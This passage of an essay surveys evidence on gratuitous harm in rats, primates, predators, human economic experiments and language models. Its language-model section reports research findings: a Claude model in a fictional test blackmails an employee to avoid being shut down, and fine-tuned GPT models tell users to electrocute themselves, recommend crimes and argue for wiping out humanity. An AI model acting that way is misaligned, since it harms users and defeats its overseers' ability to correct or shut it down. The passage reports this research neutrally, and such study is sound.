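| Preferred lever shocks the neighbour | 24 | 9 switched levers more than chance would explain |
| Same, but a plastic floor protects the neighbour | 14 | 1 switched |
| Neighbour gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 8 | None switched |
| Preferred lever shocks the neighbour, but the rat has never felt a shock | 14 | 2 switched |
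| Harmful lever pays two pellets, harmless lever one | 7 | The group pressed the harmful lever less |
| Harmful lever pays three pellets, harmless lever one | 11 | No reliable change |

The rats that switched cut their use of the harmful lever by 25% to 80%. They also hesitated before collecting their sugar after the first shocks to the neighbour, as though distracted. The rats that did not switch were just as able to change their habits, since they moved to the less popular lever as readily as the others when the researchers later made it give three pellets.

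In a follow-up by Hess, Venniro and Gould (2023), rats had to give up more to spare a cage mate. One lever gave the rat sugar and shocked its cage mate, while the other gave no reward and shocked neither rat (described in Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025, *Exploring rodent prosociality*). Males were more willing than females to go without the sugar. Hernandez-Lallement's group had found no difference between the sexes, perhaps because their rats got some sugar either way. Charron and her co-authors think the method is promising but needs further replication.

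These experiments test for more than the norm against gratuitous harm requires. A rat that shocks its neighbour for two extra pellets may still give some weight to the harm, but less than it gives to the pellets. It would then spare the neighbour if the levers were otherwise the same. The version with one pellet on each lever comes closest to testing this, though for most rats the harmful lever was still slightly easier to press, by roughly the weight of 30 grams. Fifteen of the 24 rats did not reliably change their choices to spare a cage mate, so they gave its pain little weight, if any. But none was strongly drawn to the harmful lever, which suggests that the rats that kept pressing it were indifferent rather than malicious.

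### Concern, distress or noise

A rat might avoid the harmful lever because it cares about its neighbour, because the neighbour's distress upsets it, or because it dislikes the noise. In 1962 George Rice and Priscilla Gainer found that rats would press a bar to lower another rat that was squealing and struggling in a harness, and called this altruism. A year later J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley found that rats would also press a bar to switch off a recording of white noise, so the rats in the earlier study may have been pressing only to stop the squealing.

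The plastic floor in the 2020 experiment controlled for the noise of the equipment. Rats heard the shocker as usual, but their neighbour felt nothing, and all but one of them stayed with their preferred lever. The sound of the neighbour's squeals alone probably doesn't drive the effect either, because rats that had never felt a shock heard them too and, as a group, did not move away from the harmful lever. Masserman's monkeys likewise responded more to the sight of the victim than to its cries.

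Fear for oneself is harder to rule out, because a rat that has felt shocks in the next compartment might expect to be shocked next. But when the shocks came whichever lever the rats pressed, the rats had just as much to fear and did not change levers. In a pilot study, another 12 rats had received their earlier shocks in a different box, with different smells and walls. They also moved away from the harmful lever, even though the victim was a stranger. The rats were therefore responding to the effects of their own presses, not only to a frightening place.

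Earlier pain may matter because it teaches a rat how much a shock hurts, so that it no longer underestimates *h*. It may instead leave a bad memory that the neighbour's distress revives, so that the rat changes levers to escape its own fear. Hernandez-Lallement and his colleagues acknowledge that this selfish explanation fits their data. They also injected a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region active both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another in pain. Rats given the drug kept using the harmful lever, while rats given salt water used it less. This connects avoiding harm with sharing pain, but a rat that shares its neighbour's pain could be acting for its own sake or for its neighbour's. In a press release from the Dutch academy of sciences, reprinted by Neuroscience News, Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, said, "We don't know whether our rats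 had a selfish or altruistic motivation", and added that we don't always know the motives behind human good deeds either.

One way to test whether an animal helps out of concern for a victim or to relieve its own distress is to let it leave. An animal that wants only to stop feeling bad can leave without helping the victim. *Why help others?* (Chen, Han and Yin, 2023) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a free rat could open a door to release a trapped companion. If the free rat could also escape into a dark compartment, it took longer to open the door. Other studies in the review are evidence against two further selfish explanations. Rats opened a door for a companion stuck in water but not for one on dry ground, so they were not just playing with the door. They also rescued a companion that could get out only on the far side, where the two could not meet, so they did not need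 the reward of its company.

More evidence for relief comes from drugs and brain chemistry. Chen, Martínez and Cheng report that an anti-anxiety drug made rats help less, as one would expect if their own anxiety motivated them to help. Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, measured dopamine, a chemical that rises in part of the brain when events turn out better than expected. In one task, a tone told two rats that one of them was about to receive a shock, and five seconds later a light showed which. Dopamine rose in the rat under study when the light showed that the other rat would be shocked. In a different task, rats gave up a reward to spare another rat a shock, but the dopamine signal was weaker than when they avoided a shock to themselves. Rats can apparently be glad that another rat was shocked instead of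 them and still not want to cause the shock.

*In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviews 80 studies and warns that painful or frightening methods may set off survival responses that have little to do with another animal's welfare. Many of the studies also left out basic details, such as how the animals lived. On present evidence, relief from the rat's own distress explains much of its behaviour, and concern for the other animal may or may not explain the rest.

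A rat that wants only to relieve its own distress responds to the signs of its neighbour's pain rather than the pain itself. A wall that blocked those signs would suit it as well as a harmless lever, so it would follow the norm only when it could see, hear or smell the victim. To show concern, a rat would have to avoid shocking a neighbour it could not perceive, and it is hard to see how anyone could let the rat know that the lever shocked that neighbour.

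### Chimpanzees and other animals' food

Chimpanzees are much cleverer than rats, so if intelligence made animals care about others, chimpanzees should show it more clearly. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees would harm others out of spite in *Chimpanzees Are Vengeful But Not Spiteful* (2007). They put food on a sliding table outside a chimpanzee's cage and gave the chimpanzee a rope that would collapse the table, so that nobody could reach the food. The chimpanzee often collapsed the table if another chimpanzee pulled it over and took the food. It did this much less often if an experimenter moved the food to the other chimpanzee, even though the loss was the same. People in economic experiments, by contrast, sometimes pay to make a better-off stranger poorer.

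This is weak evidence of harm aversion. Pulling a rope takes a little effort, so even a chimpanzee that gave its neighbour no weight would leave the rope alone. The experiment shows that *w* is not strongly negative when nobody has stolen anything, but not that it is above zero.

An earlier study by Jensen and others, *What's in It for Me?* (2006), suggested that chimpanzees might care little or nothing about what happens to others, at least where food is concerned. The chimpanzees could pull food towards themselves in a way that also fed a neighbour or in a way that did not. In other versions, they could feed the neighbour at no benefit to themselves, or make sure that it got nothing. They chose by what they would get themselves, regardless of what the neighbour got.

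Chimpanzees have been more generous in later experiments. Chen, Han and Yin describe one in which chimpanzees exchanged tokens for food and mostly picked the kind that also fed a partner. In another, most chimpanzees kept pressing a button that sent juice to a companion and none to themselves. Wild and captive chimpanzees also groom companions that have just lost a fight. Their behavior clearly depends on the setting, and they may care about a companion's injury without caring much whether the companion gets food. But none of these results suggests that chimpanzees are more reluctant than rhesus monkeys to harm others.

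In *Capuchin Monkeys Punish Those Who Have More* (2016), Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos gave capuchins a similar collapsible table. The monkeys pulled a rope to collapse it when a partner got the food, whether or not the partner had taken it on purpose. Frustration alone doesn't explain this, since they pulled the rope when doing so would deprive another monkey of food. This looks much more like spite than anything the chimpanzees did. Capuchins are social and clever, so neither trait guarantees that an animal will avoid harming others that have more.

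### Killing that seems pointless

Some predators kill far more than they can eat. The zoologist Hans Kruuk described several cases in *Surplus Killing by Carnivores* (1972). On one dark night in the Serengeti, spotted hyenas killed 82 Thomson's gazelles and maimed 27 more, but ate only a small part of the meat. Foxes also killed far more than they ate in English gull colonies, where the birds sat still in the dark instead of flying away.

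Kruuk argued that a full stomach stops a predator from searching for prey and stalking it, but not from killing prey already within reach. Prey normally runs away, so predators rarely have the chance to kill more than they need, and there has been little selection for a separate inhibition against doing so. The extra carcasses can also be useful, since foxes bury some of them and a predator with young may return for others. Surplus killing has little to do with intelligence, because predatory mites and damselfly larvae do it too.

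Bottlenose dolphins are a harder case because they kill porpoises but do not eat them. For *Violent Interactions Between Bottlenose Dolphins and Harbour Porpoises* (1996), Harry Ross and Ben Wilson examined harbour porpoises that had washed up around the Moray Firth in Scotland. Most had died of injuries such as broken bones and ruptured organs. The tooth marks on the bodies matched those of dolphins, and witnesses had seen dolphins attack porpoises. Similar killings have since been reported off California, where the attackers appeared to be mostly males.

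Researchers have offered several explanations for why dolphins attack porpoises. Dolphins and porpoises eat some of the same fish, so the dolphins may be driving off competitors. In 1998 Ian Patterson and colleagues reported dolphin calves with the same injuries as the porpoises and suggested that the attacks were connected with infanticide. Male mammals of many species kill infants that are not their own, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A porpoise is about the size of a dolphin calf, so the males might be practising, or they might be directing at porpoises a behaviour that benefits them when directed at calves. The attacks may also be rough play. Killer whales that eat only fish also harass porpoises off the Pacific coast of North America. Deborah Giles and colleagues (2023) collected 78 such incidents, some of them fatal, in which the whales did not eat the porpoises.

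Even a correct functional explanation would not settle whether such harm is gratuitous, because it would explain why evolution favoured the behaviour, whereas gratuitous harm is defined by the animal's own aims. A young male dolphin presumably does not throw a porpoise into the air to improve his chances of fathering calves. If he does it because the chase is exciting, the porpoise's suffering is a side effect of play, and the harm is indifferent whenever a clump of seaweed would have served just as well. The evidence does not show that he wants the porpoise to suffer, but its suffering does not stop him, even though dolphins are among the most intelligent animals.

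Chimpanzees kill each other, but the killers' community usually gains from it. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) gathered records from 18 chimpanzee communities, some going back five decades, and counted 152 killings that observers had seen, inferred or suspected. Most victims belonged to other communities, and the attackers usually outnumbered them heavily. John Mitani and colleagues (2010) reported that chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda killed many of their neighbours over ten years and then took over part of their land. Such attacks leave the attackers' community with more fruit trees and fewer rivals, even though each one may look like senseless cruelty.

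### Intelligence or social life

No one has given the same test to many species, so we can't compare how well brain size and group size predict harm aversion. A clever animal that lives alone would be especially informative. Octopuses solve puzzles and are mostly solitary. Many of them eat smaller octopuses, but they get a meal from it, so this doesn't show whether they would harm each other for no gain. Nobody seems to have tested octopuses for harm aversion by giving them a choice between two levers.

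Comparing close relatives of similar intelligence avoids part of the problem. Bonobos are about as intelligent as chimpanzees, yet Wilson and his co-authors found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. That is a small sample, and Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) later found that male bonobos attack other males more often than male chimpanzees do. Still, bonobos from different communities often feed and travel together, while chimpanzees patrol their borders. Chen, Han and Yin also mention wild female bonobos that adopted infants from other groups and cared for them for more than a year, though chimpanzees have occasionally done the same.

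The clearest evidence comes from within a single species. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a stranger of their own strain, but would free a stranger of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. The researchers then had mothers of a different strain raise some pups from birth. As adults, these rats freed strangers of their adoptive mothers' strain but not strangers of their own. They were as intelligent as other rats of their own strain, so the difference in whom they helped came from which rats they had lived with. The rats in the 2020 experiment spared strangers as well as cage mates, which is consistent with this finding because they all belonged to one strain.

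Harm aversion seems to follow social life more closely than it follows intelligence, though not in every case. Living in groups gives many animals a reason to care about their companions' distress, but it also lets chimpanzees gather enough allies to kill a neighbour safely, and it does not protect other species, such as gazelles and porpoises. The children who thought harming another group was wrong only if a rule forbade it made a similar distinction between their own group and outsiders.

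Darwin thought intelligence helped extend sympathy to outsiders. As tribes joined into larger communities, each person would see by the "simplest reason" that he should extend sympathy to everyone in the nation, including people he had never met. After that, only an artificial barrier would keep it from reaching all nations. He thought kindness to other animals came later still. In this account, reason extends sympathy that an animal already has, so it would have nothing to extend in an animal without sympathy.

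## Whether a capable learner would infer the norm from other people

An animal without sympathy could still notice which acts get others into trouble. A clever newcomer to human society who cared about nobody but wanted to predict what people will forbid and punish would have plenty of evidence, because people condemn unprovoked harm often and loudly. But nobody lists every forbidden act, so the newcomer would have to work out a general rule from a few examples.

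In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children infer moral rules from evidence by ordinary statistical reasoning and do not need an inborn moral grammar. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, Nichols also doubts that children learn such rules mainly through reward and punishment, since parents can tell a child the rule. May thinks that instruction and reward and punishment both matter, because parents seldom spell out the exceptions, and a child learns from experience that nobody gets punished for white lies.

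### From a few examples to a rule

A parent who says "don't do that" rarely explains how far the rule extends. Nichols thinks children work this out using the size principle: if several rules fit the examples and the smaller ones are contained in the larger, the smallest is the most probable, other things being equal. May illustrates this with a friend who has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, always getting a number below six. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but they are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

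The same reasoning works for rules. Suppose a narrow rule forbids 5 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids those 5 and 15 others. The learner sees three violations, drawn at random from whatever the true rule forbids, and all three are among the 5. Under the narrow rule, each particular violation had a 1 in 5 chance of being drawn, so the chance of all three was 1 in 125. Under the broad rule, those chances were 1 in 20 and 1 in 8,000. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 64 to 1, and a fourth violation among the 5 would make it 256 to 1. In general, if a rule covers *k* kinds of act, the probability of *n* particular violations is (1/*k*)ⁿ.

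A learner can still end up with the broad rule. If it initially thought the broad rule was 64 times as likely as the narrow one, the three examples would leave it undecided. A single violation from among the other 15 acts would rule out the narrow rule. The calculation also assumes that the examples come from the rule's whole range. A toddler who spends all day at home sees only relatives get hit, whether or not the rule covers strangers. If she understood why she never sees a stranger get hit, she would not treat it as evidence that hitting strangers is allowed.

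Nichols and his co-authors first used the principle to explain why people interpret moral rules so narrowly. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) argues that children can use scant and equivocal evidence to infer rules narrower than a utilitarian would want, such as a rule against causing an outcome but not against letting it happen. People inferred a rule of this kind from even one example of someone causing an outcome on purpose. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned from other rules that most rules work this way.

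Nichols explains the distinction between intended and foreseen harm similarly, and whether a rule covers both matters a good deal for gratuitous harm. A boy intends harm if he makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, but only foresees it if he sets off the fire alarm knowing that she will cry. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. If the newcomer saw people condemn only bullies who wanted to hurt someone, it could reasonably infer a norm against malicious harm that did not cover indifferent harm. That norm would allow treading on a stranger's gouty toes out of indifference. Ordinary life probably provides enough evidence to correct this, since, as May points out, people also resent carelessness, from unpaid debts to forgotten birthdays.

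### A norm that protects only the group

The size principle applies to victims as well as acts. If a learner sees people punish many harms and every victim belongs to one group, the evidence favours a rule that protects only that group. The better the learner is at statistics, the more confidently it will draw this conclusion. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) mentions the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages. A child could learn that rule without hostility towards villagers. Similar evidence might explain why some children think harming another group is wrong only if a rule forbids it.

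Partington and colleagues tested whether people infer whom a rule applies to from examples of violations. They showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each people wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from one people, with the words "This is against the rule". The adults had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other people was also breaking the rule. If all four came from a small minority, that would be a suspicious coincidence unless the rule applied only to the minority. The researchers compared the adults' answers with those of an ideal statistical learner that initially assigned equal probability to a rule for everyone and a rule for only one people.

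| Size of the group that supplied the examples | Ideal learner extends the rule to the other group | Adults extend it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | Under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The size of the group affected the adults' judgments, as the theory predicts, but they extended the rule to outsiders far more often than the ideal learner did. Children of five and six did so even more, applying the rule to outsiders 66% of the time even when the examples came from the 20% minority. Human learners seem to start by assuming that rules apply to everyone, and a newcomer without this assumption would learn narrower rules from the same evidence. But the experiment was about who may wear ribbons and hats, and people may well reason differently about who may be hurt. Partington and colleagues describe parochial morality as a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, which better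 evidence could fix.

The newcomer could also use agreement among people as a clue. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a claim was true universally or only relative to some standard. May reports that Nichols compares this to an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month and concludes that the season depends on where you are. Almost everyone condemns hurting a friend for no reason, so the newcomer would probably conclude that the rule against it is universal. People disagree much more about harming enemies and animals, so the newcomer might decide that whether this is wrong depends on whom you ask.

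May objects that learners in Nichols's theory rely mainly on what parents or society call a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. He also thinks the theory omits an important way adults change their minds. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a relative or friend came out, because they could not consistently respect that person's relationship and condemn others just like it. Reasoning helped change their minds, but it began from love for that person. The newcomer loves nobody, so it has no such inconsistency to resolve.

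None of these calculations contains *w*, the weight an agent gives to a victim's welfare. The newcomer could therefore learn the norm very well without caring about it, as someone with no interest in football can learn the offside rule. On Nichols's own theory, according to May, natural emotions are not enough to explain why moral rules motivate people. But whatever does motivate people is separate from the ability to infer rules, and a learner could have either without the other.

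### What language models have learned

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the closest real equivalent to this newcomer. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, a task that does not obviously require concern for anyone. Companies then train them further to be helpful and harmless, so their good behaviour does not come from learning to predict text alone.

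These models can easily state a norm against harm. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether, when harm was a possible side effect of their actions, they would prefer to avoid it as much as possible or to accept or increase it for the sake of their goals. Across many repetitions of this question and similar ones about honesty and good and evil, the measured rate of harmful intentions was zero for all three. The test is easy because the wording makes the respectable answer obvious.

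Applying the norm to a complicated case is harder, and it does not guarantee good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Claude model, made by Anthropic, works as an email assistant in a fictional organisation. The model learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Models that blackmailed Kyle often wrote out their reasoning first. One wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and decided that its mission mattered more. It recognised the norm that applied and broke it, but because the blackmail served a goal, this was not harm for no gain.

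### Models that turn malicious

Betley and colleagues (2025) found something closer to gratuitous harm. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

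*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. In a control, the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared. So the flaws themselves seemed to matter less than the apparent intention to hide them from a user who had not asked for them.

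The model gains nothing by telling someone to electrocute himself, and its answers sound more malicious than indifferent. But they are only text, and a program can write a villain's lines without wanting anyone to suffer.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice can cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on bad code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong advice on each subject had this effect, while correct advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice recommended robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to about the same degree, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

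### Villains in the training data

Wang's team at OpenAI think the bad examples bring out a character that the model already learned from its training text. They compared models before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and doing harm.

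If this explanation is right, the model learned both the norm and its malice from the same writing. People explain what is wrong with cruelty partly by telling stories about cruel characters, so a newcomer who had read all these stories could predict a sadist's next remark as well as a decent person's.

Nadaf tested the explanation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model identical text, told it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he blocked this pattern during training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added the pattern to a model with no bad training, the rate rose as high as 45.4%. But the block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the result does not show that one can remove the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow habit. Nadaf also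 did not reproduce the contrast between secretly flawed code and code for a security course. The supposedly harmless security-course code produced slightly more misalignment in his models' written answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil character. For each of 822 questions, they measured how closely the original model's internal representation of the question resembled its representation of the training data. After training, the model gave more evil answers to questions that were closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Models that were simply instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. Putting the same lessons into a different format, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment by about half on average, whereas a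 model that had adopted a thoroughly evil character should act evil whatever the format.

Some of the training data that causes the effect is not immoral. Li's team also used examples of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", which earlier work had found could make models misaligned. This is some evidence against the idea that the model recognises wrongdoing in its training data and extends it to new cases, though it might instead have learned to be a character who gives answers people dislike.

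Neither the cause nor the size of the effect is settled. Domingues and colleagues warn that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on which questions researchers ask, which program judges the answers and where they set the threshold. But leading questions do not seem to cause the effect, because in tests of eight models, versions trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment.

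### Lessons that carry over

Good behaviour can also spread from one setting to another. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and tested each on fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
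|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values (about 30 million) | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind (about 85 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million) | About 1% |

Showing the model what to do helped much less than showing it what to do and why. The advice to users was especially effective given how little it resembled the test. In those conversations a human faced the dilemma, and the model only talked it through. The version trained on this advice also did better than the others on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Practice on cases like the test improved the test score but not the model's behaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each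 answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate went back up to 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from such documents lasted through later training by reward. The researchers suspect that earlier models drew on the science fiction about AIs in their training data because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

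### Knowing the norm without holding to it

Several of these results suggest that a model can still know a norm after it has stopped following it. Vaugrante and colleagues made GPT-4.1 models misaligned by training them on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then asked them to describe themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 and the code models at 0.36, compared with almost zero before the training. The trivia models also behaved worse, so the ratings were roughly accurate. To describe itself as harmful, a model has to apply the word as people do, much as a person with psychopathy may know what others would call his conduct. A model playing a villain might also describe itself this way because villains in stories do, but it would still need to know what makes a villain.

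A model's internal activity also provides some evidence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score from 56% to 46%. The researchers then strengthened the pattern of activity that had represented honesty before the training, and the score rose to between 75% and 79%, so the model's representation of honesty had apparently survived. The experiment concerned honesty more directly than harm, and the same treatment only partly undid the model's other misbehaviour.

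A sceptic could reply that the models had never endorsed anything and had learned only superficially polite behaviour. A few thousand examples of bad code can make a model behave maliciously, and Wang's team found that 200 harmless examples could reverse the change. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. Behaviour that depends this much on answer length looks more like a stylistic habit than a commitment.

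The sceptic is probably right that much of this training is shallow, but that only explains how a system can know a norm without stably endorsing it. The sceptic can fairly say that these models do not show how a system with deeper training would turn out, and Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to expect better of one. In their experiments, models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to answer open questions in its spirit and to blackmail less. Even so, models gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". This difference, which is close to the one between reporting a norm and endorsing it, persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never blackmailed anyone in the tests.

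Better conduct would not show that an agent endorses the norm either, because endorsement depends on why the agent acts. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, compare someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with someone who donates to look good. Only the first responds fittingly to the situation, though the charity receives the same money. They worry that an agent trained by reward may be unable to justify its decisions except by saying that they maximised the reward. The written reasoning in Kutasov's examples is more informative than that, but the model had been trained to write it, so it is weak evidence of what produced the decision.

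The advice and the stories also worked by changing the model. Its makers chose the values and trained it until it behaved accordingly, rather than persuading an already trained model that blackmail was wrong. Another company could presumably use the same method to teach a constitution that gave no weight to outsiders, and a capable model would learn it too.

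## Why some capable adults harm others for nothing

Nearly all adults know it is wrong to hurt someone for no reason. If intelligence also made people care about this, those who hurt others anyway would mostly be poor reasoners. Psychologists and economists have measured how often ordinary adults harm a stranger when they can get away with it, and have studied prisoners and patients who seem not to mind harming others.

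### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In 2014 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues measured how much money people would give up to spare a stranger electric shocks. Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the method. The researchers divided 160 adults into anonymous pairs, and one member of each pair, the decider, sat alone at a computer. The decider chose at least 150 times between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer, such as £15 with ten shocks or £10 with seven. The shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the stranger in the other half, but the decider always got the money. Everyone had felt the shocks beforehand, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end.

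Deciders gave up 20p on average to spare themselves a shock and 40p to spare the stranger one. They wanted 30p to take an extra shock themselves and 50p to give one to the stranger. They knew their choices would stay secret, so fear of blame or retaliation does not easily explain the difference.

Researchers who use this task usually score the more painful option as (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*, where Δ*m* is the extra money, Δ*s* is the number of extra shocks and κ (kappa) is the decider's harm aversion. Dividing by 1 − κ gives Δ*m* − *w*Δ*s*, where *w* = κ/(1 − κ). This is the earlier formula *g* − *wh*, with harm counted in shocks. When the victim was a stranger, the average decider's *w* was therefore about 40p to 50p a shock. The more painful option always paid more, so nobody had the chance to shock a stranger for nothing.

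Later experiments have confirmed the basic result but found limits to it. Volz, Welborn and colleagues, in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, also found that people gave up more money to spare a stranger from shocks than to spare themselves. But the same people were very unwilling to take shocks themselves so that a stranger could profit. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people make some choices about gaining money and others about losing it. When they stood to lose money, they no longer favoured the stranger over themselves, and they chose the more painful option more often. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks, in which participants chose fewer shocks for the stranger in only 46% of trials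 and otherwise took the money. They took it even more often when the shocks were for themselves.

These limits weaken the claim that people generally give a stranger's pain more weight than their own. They matter less for gratuitous harm, because even a tiny positive *w* is enough to prevent it. But a minority may care nothing for the stranger even if people do on average. Crockett's team found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to shock others. They were also more willing to take shocks themselves, so pain in general may have bothered them less.

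### Burning other people's money

In other experiments, many people destroy a stranger's money although they get none of it. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, had 116 people, most of them students, play a betting game in groups of four. Two players in each group got extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone then saw what the others had and could anonymously destroy any of it, paying between 2p and 25p for each pound destroyed. Most players (62.5%) did so, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings to this destruction. Misunderstanding explains little of this, since 58% of the players who had heard an extra explanation and evidently understood the game still destroyed others' money.

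Envy and resentment explain more. Players usually burned the most money from the richest of the others, and those who had not received the gift burned more unearned money than money won by betting. Players who had received the gift often expected the others to burn their money. One wrote afterwards, "So I fried them first". Zizzo's later experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, put only one randomly chosen player's decision into effect. A player whose decision took effect therefore couldn't lose money to the others, but almost half of the players still chose to burn some.

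Whether envious harm is gratuitous depends on what the envious person wants. A player who destroys another player's windfall to correct an unfair distribution has an aim beyond the harm, much like someone taking revenge. But if he simply cannot bear the other player having the money, he wants something very close to the harm itself.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed a game in which players had no unfairness to correct. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. Doing so cost them nothing and gained them nothing. In the open version, the partner could see exactly how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, the partner also suffered a random loss, so he usually could not tell how much of the damage came from the student.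 Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden version.

Envy is an unlikely explanation here, because both players could expect to earn the same and students who had earned little destroyed no more than the others. The researchers tried to hide the study's purpose from the students by placing the choice in a long marketing questionnaire. But a student asked eight or ten times how much of his partner's money he wants to destroy may well conclude that destroying some is a normal part of the game.

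Students destroyed something in 39.4% of decisions, which is far less often than complete indifference might produce. They could choose any of nine amounts, from nothing to 80 cents in steps of ten. Someone who did not care about his partner and picked at random would destroy something in eight decisions out of nine, or 89%, and half of the maximum on average. In the hidden version, the students destroyed 20.4% of the maximum. Some of them may have written "0" out of laziness instead of concern, so the comparison does not show that they cared. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that most of them were malicious.

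### Fear of being harmed first

Players may also destroy money because they expect their partners to do it to them. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews many versions of the game, including a single-round one by Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann in which players paid a fifth of the amount they destroyed. About a quarter of players destroyed money when they could hide what they had done, and 56% of those who did so expected their partner to do the same. Destroying a partner's money doesn't protect one's own in this game, so the motive is closer to revenge in advance than to self-defence.

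Experimenters can remove that motive by letting only one player do harm. Abbink and Thomas de Haan did this in a "first-strike" game, where a player can pay to wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike back. Simunovic and colleagues ran a simpler version. Kessler and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues, also had people decide whether to destroy the money of someone who could not harm them.

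| Experiment | Harm when both players could strike | Harm when only one could |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 78% | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | About half | 4% |
| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | – | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | – | About 11% |

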